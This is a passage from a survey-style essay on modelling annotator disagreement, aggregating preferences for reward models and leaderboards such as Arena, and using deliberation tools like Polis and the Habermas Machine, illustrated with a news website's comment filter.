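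The annotators have no part in the decision. They rated some comments once, for pay, and the system predicts how they would rate others. They never discuss a case or learn that they have "served" on a jury. Jury Learning does improve on a majority vote in one respect, because someone chooses the jury deliberately. The training data also amount to a jury, but nobody chose it deliberately, and in this case it was 74 per cent White. However, Jury Learning gives more control to whoever chooses the jurors, and the website would still have to decide whether that person should be an engineer, a moderator or someone from the groups under attack.

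### The 2025 shared task

Researchers often compare methods through a shared task, in which teams get the same data and an organiser scores their predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third shared task on learning with disagreements. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. In one half of the task, teams predicted the soft label for each item, and the organisers scored these predictions by Manhattan or Wasserstein distance. In the other half, teams predicted each annotator's answer.

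The table below gives the per-annotator errors, from 0 (perfect) to 1. For the two datasets with rating scales, sarcasm and paraphrase, the error is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating, as a fraction of the scale. For the other two, it is based on the share of labels predicted wrongly.

| Task | Items | Annotators | Best system | Always giving the commonest label |
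|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in conversations | 7,036 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 500 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The gains were largest on the two datasets where the same four people had labelled every item. The best systems on those datasets also used the annotators' written explanations, which most datasets lack. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, the best system was only slightly better than giving everyone the most common label, and no other team's system was significantly better than that baseline. The website's data would probably look more like the irony dataset.

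Teams using large language models took first and second place overall. The winning team, Opt-ICL, trained a model on more than 40 other datasets in which annotators disagreed, and then on each contest dataset. To predict someone's answer, it put as many of that person's earlier labels into the prompt as would fit. The runners-up, DeMeVa, used ten examples per person. Opt-ICL found that including a person's earlier labels produced large gains, while age, gender and other traits made almost no difference. Another team, however, got better results by adding nationality and ethnicity to a smaller model.

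Larger models did not always do better, however. The third-placed system used BERT, a much smaller and older type of language model, and had the lowest per-annotator error on both datasets with four annotators. One team that sampled repeated answers from a large model had an error of 0.414 on irony, which was worse than always predicting the most common label.

All three leading teams built their soft labels by predicting each annotator's answers and adding them up. But on irony, a team called PromotionGo used no information about the annotators and still tied for first place in predicting soft labels. It had trained its models to minimise Manhattan distance, the measure the organisers used to score them.

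### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Models often do better at mathematics when they write out their reasoning before answering. It is less obvious that this should help them predict disagreement, because reasoning is usually meant to produce one answer.

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether reasoning helps. According to Xu and Jurgens, Ni and colleagues found that simple step-by-step reasoning helped models trained on human feedback to predict disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning mainly determined which answer ranked first and did little to make the predicted shares accurate. The two findings are compatible if reasoning helps a model identify "toxic" as the most likely answer for our comment but leaves its probability at 0.95 when it should be 0.60. Accuracy would then improve, but the prediction of the minority's share might not.

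One team in the shared task tried a technique from mathematics in which a model produces several solutions and a scoring step picks the best, but the technique did not transfer well. Averaging the attempts worked better, perhaps because picking one answer makes most sense when only one is right. Another team had a model write 128 explanations for each pair of sentences, measured how much they conflicted, and used the result to help predict the soft label. That team tied for first place on that task. A team that wants to use reasoning should therefore treat several lines of reasoning as evidence of disagreement, and score the resulting distribution as well as the top answer.

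### What has improved

The clearest gain is in predicting the distribution of people's answers, and simple methods achieve most of it. Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets. The two best were training on soft labels and treating each annotator's answer as a separate example. Both usually beat training on the majority label, and they often matched or beat methods designed to optimise the evaluation measure being used. The second method can require much more computation, since a dataset with 100 labels per item becomes 100 times larger.

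One of the six datasets shows that the benefit extends beyond matters of taste. In it, practising lawyers marked which of 33 areas of law applied to legal problems described by people seeking help in Australia. The lawyers agreed only modestly, partly because they had different specialisms.

There is weaker evidence that these methods also predict the majority label better. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on soft labels came closer than standard models to the human distributions for hate speech, abuse, irony and stance. They also report that one of their models raised the F1 score for hate speech, averaged over the two labels, from 48.6 to 72.3. But always answering "not hateful" would have scored 47.8, so the standard model had hardly learned to recognise hate speech. Accuracy rose only from 91.5 to 91.7 per cent. A better-trained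 standard model might have closed much of the gap.

### New annotators and new datasets

Every annotator in the shared task's test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't directly measure how well systems predict new people's labels. The website will often need such predictions, because most of its readers have never labelled anything. Orlikowski and colleagues tested new annotators and found that demographic traits added almost nothing.

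A few labels from each new person may be a better starting point. DeMeVa came second using ten examples per annotator, and its error on sarcasm was 0.172, compared with 0.239 for predicting the most common label. The website could ask a new panel member to judge ten comments and use those answers to predict the rest. These predictions might be less accurate than in the contest, because DeMeVa could select the ten most useful examples from everything the person had labelled.

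Transfer between datasets looks harder. Xu and Jurgens warn that patterns of disagreement are highly specific to a dataset and subject, and that models may learn the quirks of one set of labels. Extra training on more than 40 datasets improved Opt-ICL's results only for irony. Before adopting a model trained on other annotators' labels, the website should test it on a few hundred comments that its own panel has judged.

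### Why fairness checks stop at describing gaps

A low average error can hide a large error for one group. In the Jury Learning study, the standard model's predictions differed from Black annotators' ratings by 1.12 on average and from Asian annotators' by 0.83. Jury Learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. Publishing the error for each group makes it harder to overlook one.

Xu and Jurgens observe that most fairness checks in this field measure a gap between groups without defining what result would be fair. Closing the gap may not be enough, because equal error does not guarantee equal influence. Suppose six of ten annotators find a comment harmful and four find it harmless. The four belong to the group the comment mentions, and it contains a slur that the group has reclaimed. A filter could predict all ten answers with no error for either group, and the website could still delete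 the comment because six people outvoted four.

Xu and Jurgens suggest borrowing definitions from research on fairness in machine learning. Statistical parity, for example, could require the filter to remove the same share of posts from each group. That is easy to check but could be wrong if some groups receive or write more abuse. Equal opportunity could require the filter to catch the same share of toxic comments aimed at each group. But annotators disagree about which comments are toxic, so to check this, the website would first have to decide whose judgement to use, perhaps that of the people each comment is aimed at.

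They also mention newer measures of whether a model preserves the pattern of who agrees with whom. These would show when a model makes a minority sound like everyone else, but not how much weight the minority should have, which no measure can determine from the labels alone. The website needs to state its standard first, such as giving targets of abuse at least as much influence as other readers, and then measure whether the filter meets it.

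### Seven requirements for evaluating subjectivity

Khurana and colleagues propose a broader set of tests. For the website's filter, their seven requirements would be:

1. Recognise whether a comment allows more than one valid judgement.
2. Recognise whether that is because information is missing, because people hold different views, or both.
3. Recognise what in the comment causes the difference.
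4. Predict people's judgements accurately.
5. Reflect how common each judgement is.
6. Represent minority views as well as dominant ones.
7. Present the differences to users without overloading them.

They compared these requirements with the evaluations in 64 papers. Most papers concentrated on the fourth. None explicitly tested the second or looked at the seventh, and only one directly tested the third. Their search was not exhaustive and usually only one person coded each paper, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the papers clearly neglected the second and seventh requirements.

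The second requirement matters because a moderator who reads the thread can resolve a disagreement caused by missing information, but not one caused by differing views. A filter would get the same score in both cases under every measure in the table of distances.

The last two requirements can conflict. Khurana and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a system should mention an opinion that only one person holds and whether users want to hear from people unlike themselves. A team can use the list to find gaps in its testing, but it has to decide how much of each requirement its users need.

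### From a prediction to a decision

Suppose the second filter is right about every comment, so that an output of 0.60 means exactly 60 per cent of readers find the comment toxic. The website still has to leave the comment up or take it down. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) note that soft measures test whether a model matches the human distribution, not whether it leads to good decisions.

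Their alternative penalises each mistake according to the votes. The penalty is the absolute value of ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)), which is about 0.34 for a six-to-four split and 2.40 when all ten annotators agree. Getting a unanimous comment wrong therefore counts about seven times as much as getting a six-to-four one wrong. On the Civil Comments data, a simple model got 5.3 per cent of comments wrong but incurred only 1.8 per cent of the possible penalty, because most of its mistakes were on contested comments.

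This is a sensible way to separate serious errors from close calls, but it still treats the majority's answer as correct. If nine annotators see nothing wrong with a comment and the tenth recognises a coded insult against her own group, removing the comment counts as a fairly serious mistake.

The website could instead decide for itself how harmful each mistake is. Suppose leaving the comment up does a fixed amount of harm for each reader who finds it toxic, and removing it does a fixed amount for each reader who does not. If the two harms are equal, the website should remove any comment that more than half of readers find toxic, including this one. If removing a comment does twice as much harm as leaving it up, the threshold rises to two-thirds and this comment stays up. If leaving it up does twice as much harm, the threshold falls to one-third, and the website should remove even a comment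 that 40 per cent of readers find toxic.

The filter's prediction is the same in all three cases. The website might also hide the comment behind a warning or send it to a moderator, and it might give more weight to harming the person under attack than to annoying a passing reader. A more accurate filter would help the website apply any such rule, but someone would still have to decide which rule to use.

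## Combining disagreeing judgements into one result

The website's threshold for removing a comment is an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one result. Gold labels, leaderboards and reward models also require aggregation rules. A leaderboard turns thousands of choices between two models' replies into a single ranking. A reward model learns from people's choices how to score any reply, and developers use its scores to train a language model in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

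Teams do not always notice that they have chosen a rule for combining judgements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that many systems have such a rule in their training objective, often without anyone having examined whether it is a good one. Teams can use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences, to identify the rule and work out what it does when people disagree.

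### One set of votes, two winners

Suppose the website's operators want a chatbot to tell people why the filter removed their comments, and ask 100 readers to rank three draft explanations. Draft A is short and blunt, B explains the rule at length, and C is a clumsier paraphrase of B.

| Number of readers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A | B | C |
| 49 | B | C | A |

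Under majority vote, an option wins if more than half of the voters choose it. A is the first choice of 51 readers, so A wins.

Pairwise majority compares options two at a time, and the option most people prefer wins each comparison. An option that beats every other option is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. For example, if A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 100 to 0, then A is the Condorcet winner.

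The Borda score is an option's average share of the vote against the others:

A: (0.51 + 0.51) / 2 = 0.51

B: (0.49 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.745

C: (0.49 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.245

By this rule B wins easily.

Leaderboards and reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option x a score r(x) and predicts choices from the differences between scores:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

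A computer then finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. For these votes, the scores are about 0 for A, 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C, so B wins again. The model predicts that B would beat A 67 per cent of the time, although only 49 of the 100 readers prefer B to A.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, state the general result that if each option can receive any score and there are enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options in the order of their Borda scores. The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each option's predicted average share of the vote equals its real one. For B, the model predicts 0.67 against A and 0.82 against C, which average 0.745, as do the real shares of 0.49 and 1.00. Since raising an option's score always raises its predicted average, the option with the higher Borda score must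 also have the higher Bradley–Terry score. The key equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied the result to RLHF.

People disagree about whether B is a bad winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a similar case, in which three of five people share a favourite colour but another colour wins, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda score favours widely acceptable options. Here, 49 readers rank A last and none rank B last.

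The problem is that adding C made B win, even though no reader changed their mind about A and B. If the website had offered only those two, A would have won by 51 to 49. C is a worse copy of B, so B won because someone wrote the same explanation twice. Beating a real alternative might have been evidence of B's broad appeal.

The result also depends on how the website stores the votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before they fit the model. The fitted model then ranks options by how many pairwise majorities they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. That guarantee applies only to the labels collected,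 and one person's answer may differ from what most people would say.

### Public leaderboards

Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known leaderboard based on people's preferences. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor types a prompt and sees replies from two unnamed models. The visitor can choose either reply, call it a tie or say that both are bad, and only then learns the models' names. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, so its rankings have the same strengths and weaknesses as the Borda score.

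*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that rankings based on such votes reward replies for seeming helpful and do little to ensure that they are accurate, honest or safe. Other user ratings have the same weakness.

A separate criticism is that Arena favours some companies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), as summarised in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. It also found that Arena showed companies' closed models to voters more often than open ones, which gave those companies more data. The Decoder reported that Meta tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Meta later acknowledged that it had entered a chatbot optimised for the leaderboard, and the ordinary version did significantly worse.

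Private testing can raise a company's score even if all its versions are equally good. Every score contains some random error, and the highest score among ten identical models averages about 1.5 standard errors above their true score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulated what companies could gain from submitting copies, using Arena's largest leaderboards as of 1 January 2026. The simulation assumed that Arena's published scores were exactly right, which favoured Arena. Copies helped more on leaderboards such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer votes.

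Arena said it would make improvements but disputed some of the critics' facts. For example, it put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9 per cent, not 8.8 per cent. The difference affects how far the leaderboard favours closed models, but does not remove the advantage of entering many versions and publishing one. In February 2026, Arena released its ranking software, so outsiders can check the calculation.

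A model's rank can depend on which other models are present, just as A's did on C. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using about 100,000 Arena votes for 55 models. Including or excluding one family of models moved other models by up to four places relative to the rest. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some but not all of these shifts. People can exploit this weakness deliberately, though doing so would take far more effort on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has over five million votes.

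One defence resembles a voting rule used in Nauru. Kiribati uses the Borda count for some elections, while Nauru uses a variant in which a first place is worth 1 point, a second place 1/2 and a third place 1/3. Researchers have found people trying to manipulate the vote in both countries, apparently with much less success in Nauru. When Fleisig and colleagues similarly gave more weight to wins by highly placed models, the most that any model could gain from extra entries fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

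Even when users vote honestly on a fixed list of models, the leaderboard can fail to reflect the preferences of a large group. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) compare two populations of users who rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60 per cent of users rank them from a to f and 40 per cent rank them in the opposite order. The second consists of ten equally large groups, each with a different ranking. The votes between any two models split the same way in both populations, so the leaderboard is the same, with a, b and c on top. Everyone in the second population has their favourite model among these three, but 40 per cent of the first population like these three least.

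Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for this. If a leaderboard shows a top k, no more than one user in k should prefer some model outside it to every model inside it. In the divided population, the top three fails this test because 40 per cent of users prefer f to all three, and the limit is 33 per cent. In simulations based on Arena data, the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes failed for the top four or five, while their own method passed at every length. But it has to choose which models to show each user based on that user's earlier answers, so it does not work on votes Arena has already collected. The simulated users also had stable preferences that clustered by type of prompt, which may not be true of real users.

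The real votes show some evidence of such divisions. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grouped Arena's votes by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models that divided the groups most, two randomly chosen groups disagreed about which model was better 42 to 47 per cent of the time. Someone who writes prompts in Polish may therefore learn little from the overall ranking.

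### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

The website might respond by using pairwise majorities instead of Borda scores, since adding C never changes whether A beats B. But suppose its readers fall into three equal groups:

| Share of readers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | A | B | C |
| One-third | B | C | A |
| One-third | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of readers can prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, even though each reader ranks the three consistently. The majority preferences then form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. All three Borda scores are 0.5, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives a tie, as it would if every reader had tossed a coin. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that choosing a single winner by Borda score fails to represent people's preferences when there is no Condorcet winner.

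It is unclear how often real preferences form cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* cites a 2025 result that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but this cannot be true of every population. If 51 per cent of readers share one ranking, as in the vote on A, B and C, adding more readers in the same proportions will not create a cycle.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid all of these problems. His theorem applies when two or more people rank at least three options and a rule combines their rankings into a collective one, possibly with ties. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

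1. It produces a consistent collective ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
3. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No one person's preferences always decide the result regardless of everyone else's.

Pairwise majority meets the last three conditions but fails the first, because it can produce a cycle, which is not a ranking. The Borda rule fails the third. Suppose the 49 readers who put A last moved C below it. A's score would rise to 0.755 while B's stayed at 0.745, so A would overtake B although no reader had changed their mind about which of the two was better.

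Arrow's theorem therefore rules out a replacement for the Bradley–Terry model that ranks three or more options fairly, by these standards, for every population, but it allows rules that work well for particular populations. If people's opinions lie along a single line, such as from strict to lenient, and each person prefers options closer to their own position, pairwise majorities do not form cycles. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, so it is no objection to labelling a comment "toxic" or "not toxic" by majority vote. It also does not rule out rules that use the strength of people's preferences or produce something other than a ranking.

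*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examines how other differences between elections and reward models affect what the classic results mean. Arrow assumed that everybody ranks a fixed list, but the people who train a reward model see only a tiny fraction of the replies a chatbot could give. The model has to score the rest, and it also has to work for new prompts and for users who never took part, so it can fail in ways that an ordinary vote cannot.

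### How a reward model can overrule everyone

If every reader prefers one explanation to another, the Borda rule always ranks the preferred one higher. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model may not, because it calculates all scores from the same set of learned numbers, so changing one score changes others.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that a reward model scores each reply by multiplying its length by a learned number θ. The training data compare three replies of 100, 120 and 300 words. Every reader likes the 300-word reply best and prefers the 100-word reply to the 120-word one, which adds only padding. A positive θ ranks both pairs containing the longest reply correctly but gets the third pair wrong, while a negative θ gets only the third pair right. The best fit is positive, so the model scores the 120-word reply above the 100-word one, although every reader prefers the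 shorter reply.

Real reward models use far more information than length, but comparisons can compete in the same way. A linear reward model scores a reply by adding up its features, each multiplied by a learned weight. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, for a broad class of training objectives including the standard one, some set of replies and annotators will make such a model reverse a unanimous preference. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that no linear reward model can reproduce the Borda rule in general.

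The proof shows that the failure can happen, but not that it is common, and complete agreement is rare. Hollender and Kraiczy also showed in 2026 that changing the weights in the Bradley–Terry objective can restore agreement with unanimous preferences. A developer can still easily test for the failure by collecting pairs on which every annotator agreed and checking whether the reward model ranks them the same way.

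### What comparisons hide

A comparison records which explanation a reader prefers but not how strongly. In the vote between A and B, the 51 readers who chose A might barely care which one they get, while the other 49 find A insulting. Or the 51 might find B impossible to follow, while the 49 only slightly prefer its tone. The vote is 51 to 49 in both cases, but B would do more good in the first and A in the second.

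If people are inconsistent, their choices contain some information about how strongly they prefer an option, because someone with a weak preference will often pick the option they like less. But Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that no method can always recover the average value that people place on each reply, even with two people, two replies and unlimited comparisons.

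Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much benefit this can cost. They let each person value each reply between 0 and 1 and choose between two replies according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

P(person chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y)))

Here u is the value a person places on a reply, and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 chooses the one they value more 99 per cent of the time. If the values differ by only 0.1, they choose it 62 per cent of the time.

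Now suppose that a fifth of users value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, perhaps because only A is in language they understand. The other four-fifths value A at 0 and B at 0.1. At β = 5, A gets 50.07 per cent of the votes, almost a tie. But A's average value is 0.20 and B's is 0.08, so A provides two and a half times as much benefit. If the developer had many replies like B to choose from, A would barely stand out in the votes.

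Distortion is the size of this loss in the worst case. It is the average benefit of the best possible choice divided by the average benefit of what the rule chose, so 1 means that nothing was lost. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

in every population when there are many options. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best rule may deliver only 40 per cent of the benefit that was possible. The guarantee for the Borda rule, and so for an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit, is weaker. Its distortion cannot exceed the square of the same expression, or about 6.4, and for large β it can reach at least β itself, twice the minimum.

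The bounds get worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the reply they prefer reveals nothing about how much they prefer it.

Training makes matters worse because developers usually stop the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. If this puts the best reply out of reach, the reward model is used to choose between less common replies that it may have scored badly. Gölz and colleagues found that the worst-case loss from RLHF can then grow exponentially with β, or have no limit if the pairs shown to people are related in certain ways. They have a similar concern about leaderboards, because Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

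These are worst cases, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss. They also measure only average benefit and assume that one person's 0.5 means the same as another's. Their main use is to compare rules and to show that collecting more answers of the same kind will not always help.

### Remedies and their limits

**Weights for near-duplicates.** Procaccia and colleagues reduce the influence of replies that closely resemble others. Suppose A beats B by 54 to 46, and another reply, D, loses to A by 60 to 40 and to B by 66 to 34. The Borda scores are 0.57 for A and 0.56 for B, so A wins. If the data include two equally liked versions of D, the scores become 0.58 and 0.59, and B wins. Counting the two versions as one restores A's lead. In a small experiment with language models as annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one.

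The method assumes that people are almost indifferent between near-duplicates, but the website's readers all preferred B to C, its clumsier copy. Giving B and C half the usual weight each would still leave B ahead of A. Somebody also has to decide how to measure similarity. "Take this with food" and "Do not take this with food" use nearly the same words, and a measure that treated them as duplicates could cause harm.

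**Two comparisons per person.** Suppose that half of all readers rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common, so one comparison from each reader cannot tell these populations apart. Two comparisons can, because everyone in the divided population who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while only a third of those in the mixed population do.

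According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough, under some assumptions, to work out how common each type of preference is. A developer could then choose the balance between people that it thinks is right. An important limitation is that the proofs use simple linear models of people's preferences. The developer must also record which answers came from the same person, which creates privacy risks. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel, though a slow answer could instead mean that the person was distracted.

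**Maximal lotteries.** Instead of naming one winner, this rule gives each option a probability. It chooses the probabilities p so that the lottery does not lose, on average, to any option y:

Σ p(x) × M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y

where M(x, y) is the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. In the three-way cycle, each explanation gets a probability of one-third, much as a good player of rock, paper, scissors plays each move a third of the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. The website would therefore always show A in the original vote, with or without C.

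The rule is also limited because it gives nothing to the 49 readers who like A least. A margin of two has the same effect as a margin of 98. When the rule does mix several options, people get different treatment by chance. This may be fine for two styles of explanation, but it would be hard to justify for a decision about whose comment stays up.

Maximal lotteries can also change abruptly when the mix of voters changes. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. Model 1 gets all the probability if 51 per cent of voters are English speakers, but if only 49 per cent are, models 1 and 3 each get just under half.

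Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust version of the lottery that protects the group it serves worst. On Arena votes, the ordinary lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided it among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. This improved results for the worst-served language group and made them modestly worse for the best-served. But the method can protect only groups that can be identified in the data. The Arena data identified people only by the language they wrote in, so the method would not protect a minority of English speakers with unusual needs.

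Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training. It trains a language model, without a reward model, to produce replies that people would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model, usually by training it against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method achieves the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee from one comparison per person, and keeps this guarantee when the model has to stay close to its original behaviour. At β = 5, the guarantee still allows a loss of 60 per cent. Halpern and colleagues add that maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact copies but can be affected by near-copies, however similar they are.

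### What mathematics cannot choose

All of these rules start from a list of people whose votes count, and no theorem determines who should be on it or how much each vote should count. Suppose the 49 readers who preferred B have all had comments removed, and so have needed an explanation, while the other 51 have not. If the website asks only those 49, B wins unanimously. If it asks everyone but counts each of the 49 as 1.1 votes, B beats A by 53.9 to 51.

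The website must also decide what a good result is. Suppose it has two equally large groups of users and knows how much each group would benefit, on a scale from 0 to 10, from each of three filter settings.

| Setting | Benefit to group 1 | Benefit to group 2 | Total | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| Middle | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| Strict | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

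The lenient setting produces the greatest total benefit. The strict one is best for whichever group is worse off. The middle one has the highest product of benefits. Economists call this standard Nash welfare, and Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broad approval over polarising outcomes. All three standards use the same numbers, and even perfect information about every user would not settle which to apply. The users could discuss the question together, or the website's operators could decide it alone, but someone should write the standard down before seeing the scores. Otherwise the operators can choose whichever standard supports the setting they already wanted.

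## Alternatives to one averaged verdict

Every rule for combining votes gives the news website one result, even when its readers disagree. The website could instead look for rules that opposing groups of readers both accept, or bring readers together to discuss the question. It could also show readers several views, or let each group run its own version of the filter.

### What averaging removes

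These options are worthwhile partly because averaging discards knowledge. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) uses "perspectival homogenization" for any step in building or testing a system that leaves out or weakens relevant disagreement without good reason. A majority vote leaves disagreement out, and an average weakens it. For example, if nine people rate the danger of a reply at 1 out of 10 and the tenth rates it at 10, the average is 1.9, which looks like mild concern from everyone.

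Fazelpour and Fleisher give four reasons why disagreement helps people get things right. First, people with different backgrounds know different things and tend to make different mistakes. Second, those who have faced a form of oppression, and worked with others to understand and resist it, may recognise abuse that everyone else misses, though belonging to the group is not enough. Third, disagreement makes people give reasons and look for evidence. Fourth, it shows how far to trust a result. If a team learns that annotators were split over a type of post, it should be less confident in a filter trained on their labels.

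All of this applies beyond matters of taste. Doctors disagree when they label patient records, and testing a model for security risks takes several kinds of expertise. But a diverse team adds little on routine tasks, and argument helps only if people hear one another's reasons. If ten crowd workers rate a comment separately, their ratings will show the website that the comment is contested, but the workers will learn nothing from one another.

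### Statements that separate groups accept

Polis is an online tool for discussions among large numbers of people. Participants vote on short comments, and software sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes how Polis finds comments that every group tends to accept. It first estimates the chance that a random member of each group agrees with a comment:

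agreement rate = (agree votes + 1) / (total votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one-half when a group has cast few votes. Multiplying the groups' rates gives the comment's group-informed consensus.

Suppose 100 readers vote on two rules for the website's filter, and Polis sorts them into groups of 80 and 20.

| Rule | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Total | Group-informed consensus |
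|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete insults | 72 | 4 | 76 | 73/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| Hide insults behind a warning | 52 | 13 | 65 | 53/82 × 14/22 ≈ 0.41 |

Deleting insults has more support overall, but hiding them scores twice as high because most people in both groups accept it. The measure is meant to stop a large group from deciding the outcome alone. Like Nash welfare, it multiplies instead of adding, but it counts each group once whatever its size, so members of small groups have more influence. One more supporter in the group of 20 would raise the score for hiding insults by 0.029, compared with 0.008 for one more in the group of 80.

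The result therefore depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no one right way to do this. If the software had divided the same votes into two groups of 50, with each rule's supporters spread evenly between them, deleting insults would have scored 0.56 and hiding them 0.41, which would have changed the winner.

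A small, united group can also block almost anything. If all 80 people in the large group supported a rule and all 20 in the small one opposed it, the score would be about 0.04. This protects the 20 whether they are the targets of abuse or the abusers. The website could use the measure to find a compromise worth considering, but it should not let a low score decide whether people deserve protection.

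The website could also publish more than one statement. According to *Habermolt* (2026), Fish and colleagues have worked out how to choose a set of statements that represents people's opinions proportionally. The website would no longer be seeking a single text that everyone accepts, but its readers would at least see which positions were common.

### Letting people deliberate

Polis finds existing agreement, whereas a discussion might create some. In 2024, the STELA project used focus groups to find out how communities thought a language model should behave. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, report that STELA's 44 participants appear to have been well paid and had room to debate. STELA's researchers then reconciled the groups' views into one set of general rules, including that a model "should not pretend to know the user personally".

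So the participants had a better discussion than a survey allows, but the project still ended with a single verdict. Peter and Devlin object that such general rules may not suit every use. For example, the rule against pretending to know the user is sensible for a medical chatbot but would spoil a video game in which the player meets an old friend.

The other well-known project from 2024 is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a group writes their opinion on a social or political issue. A language model then drafts statements that the group might endorse, and a reward model predicts how much each draft would appeal to the members. The members criticise the resulting statement, and the system revises it to win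 as much approval as possible.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators a little over 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues found no such change when people only shared their opinions, so reading what others thought does not explain the change. The preference was modest, but even a tie would have been useful, because a model can summarise far more opinions than a human mediator can.

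Critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards it. A practical concern is that a system trained to win approval will write what people are willing to endorse, and a group can become less divided either because its dissenters learned something or because they gave up. If they gave up and only they had noticed a problem, the group has lost what Fazelpour and Fleisher wanted to keep.

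*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests, as a partial answer, that the same kind of system could state where a group agrees and where it disagrees, and leave the disagreements to a vote or a negotiation. For example, the website's readers might agree that threats should be removed but remain split over reclaimed slurs. A statement that said so would be more useful to a moderator than a vague one that everybody endorsed. According to the essay, however, researchers have done relatively little to test how well language models support deliberation.

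Taking part also takes time. *Habermolt* points out that an AI mediator saves the mediator work, but participants still have to read, write and come back. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people. These are much like the pluralistic agents that Anthis and colleagues tested, and people were less satisfied with those agents than with speaking for themselves.

### Models that express more than one view

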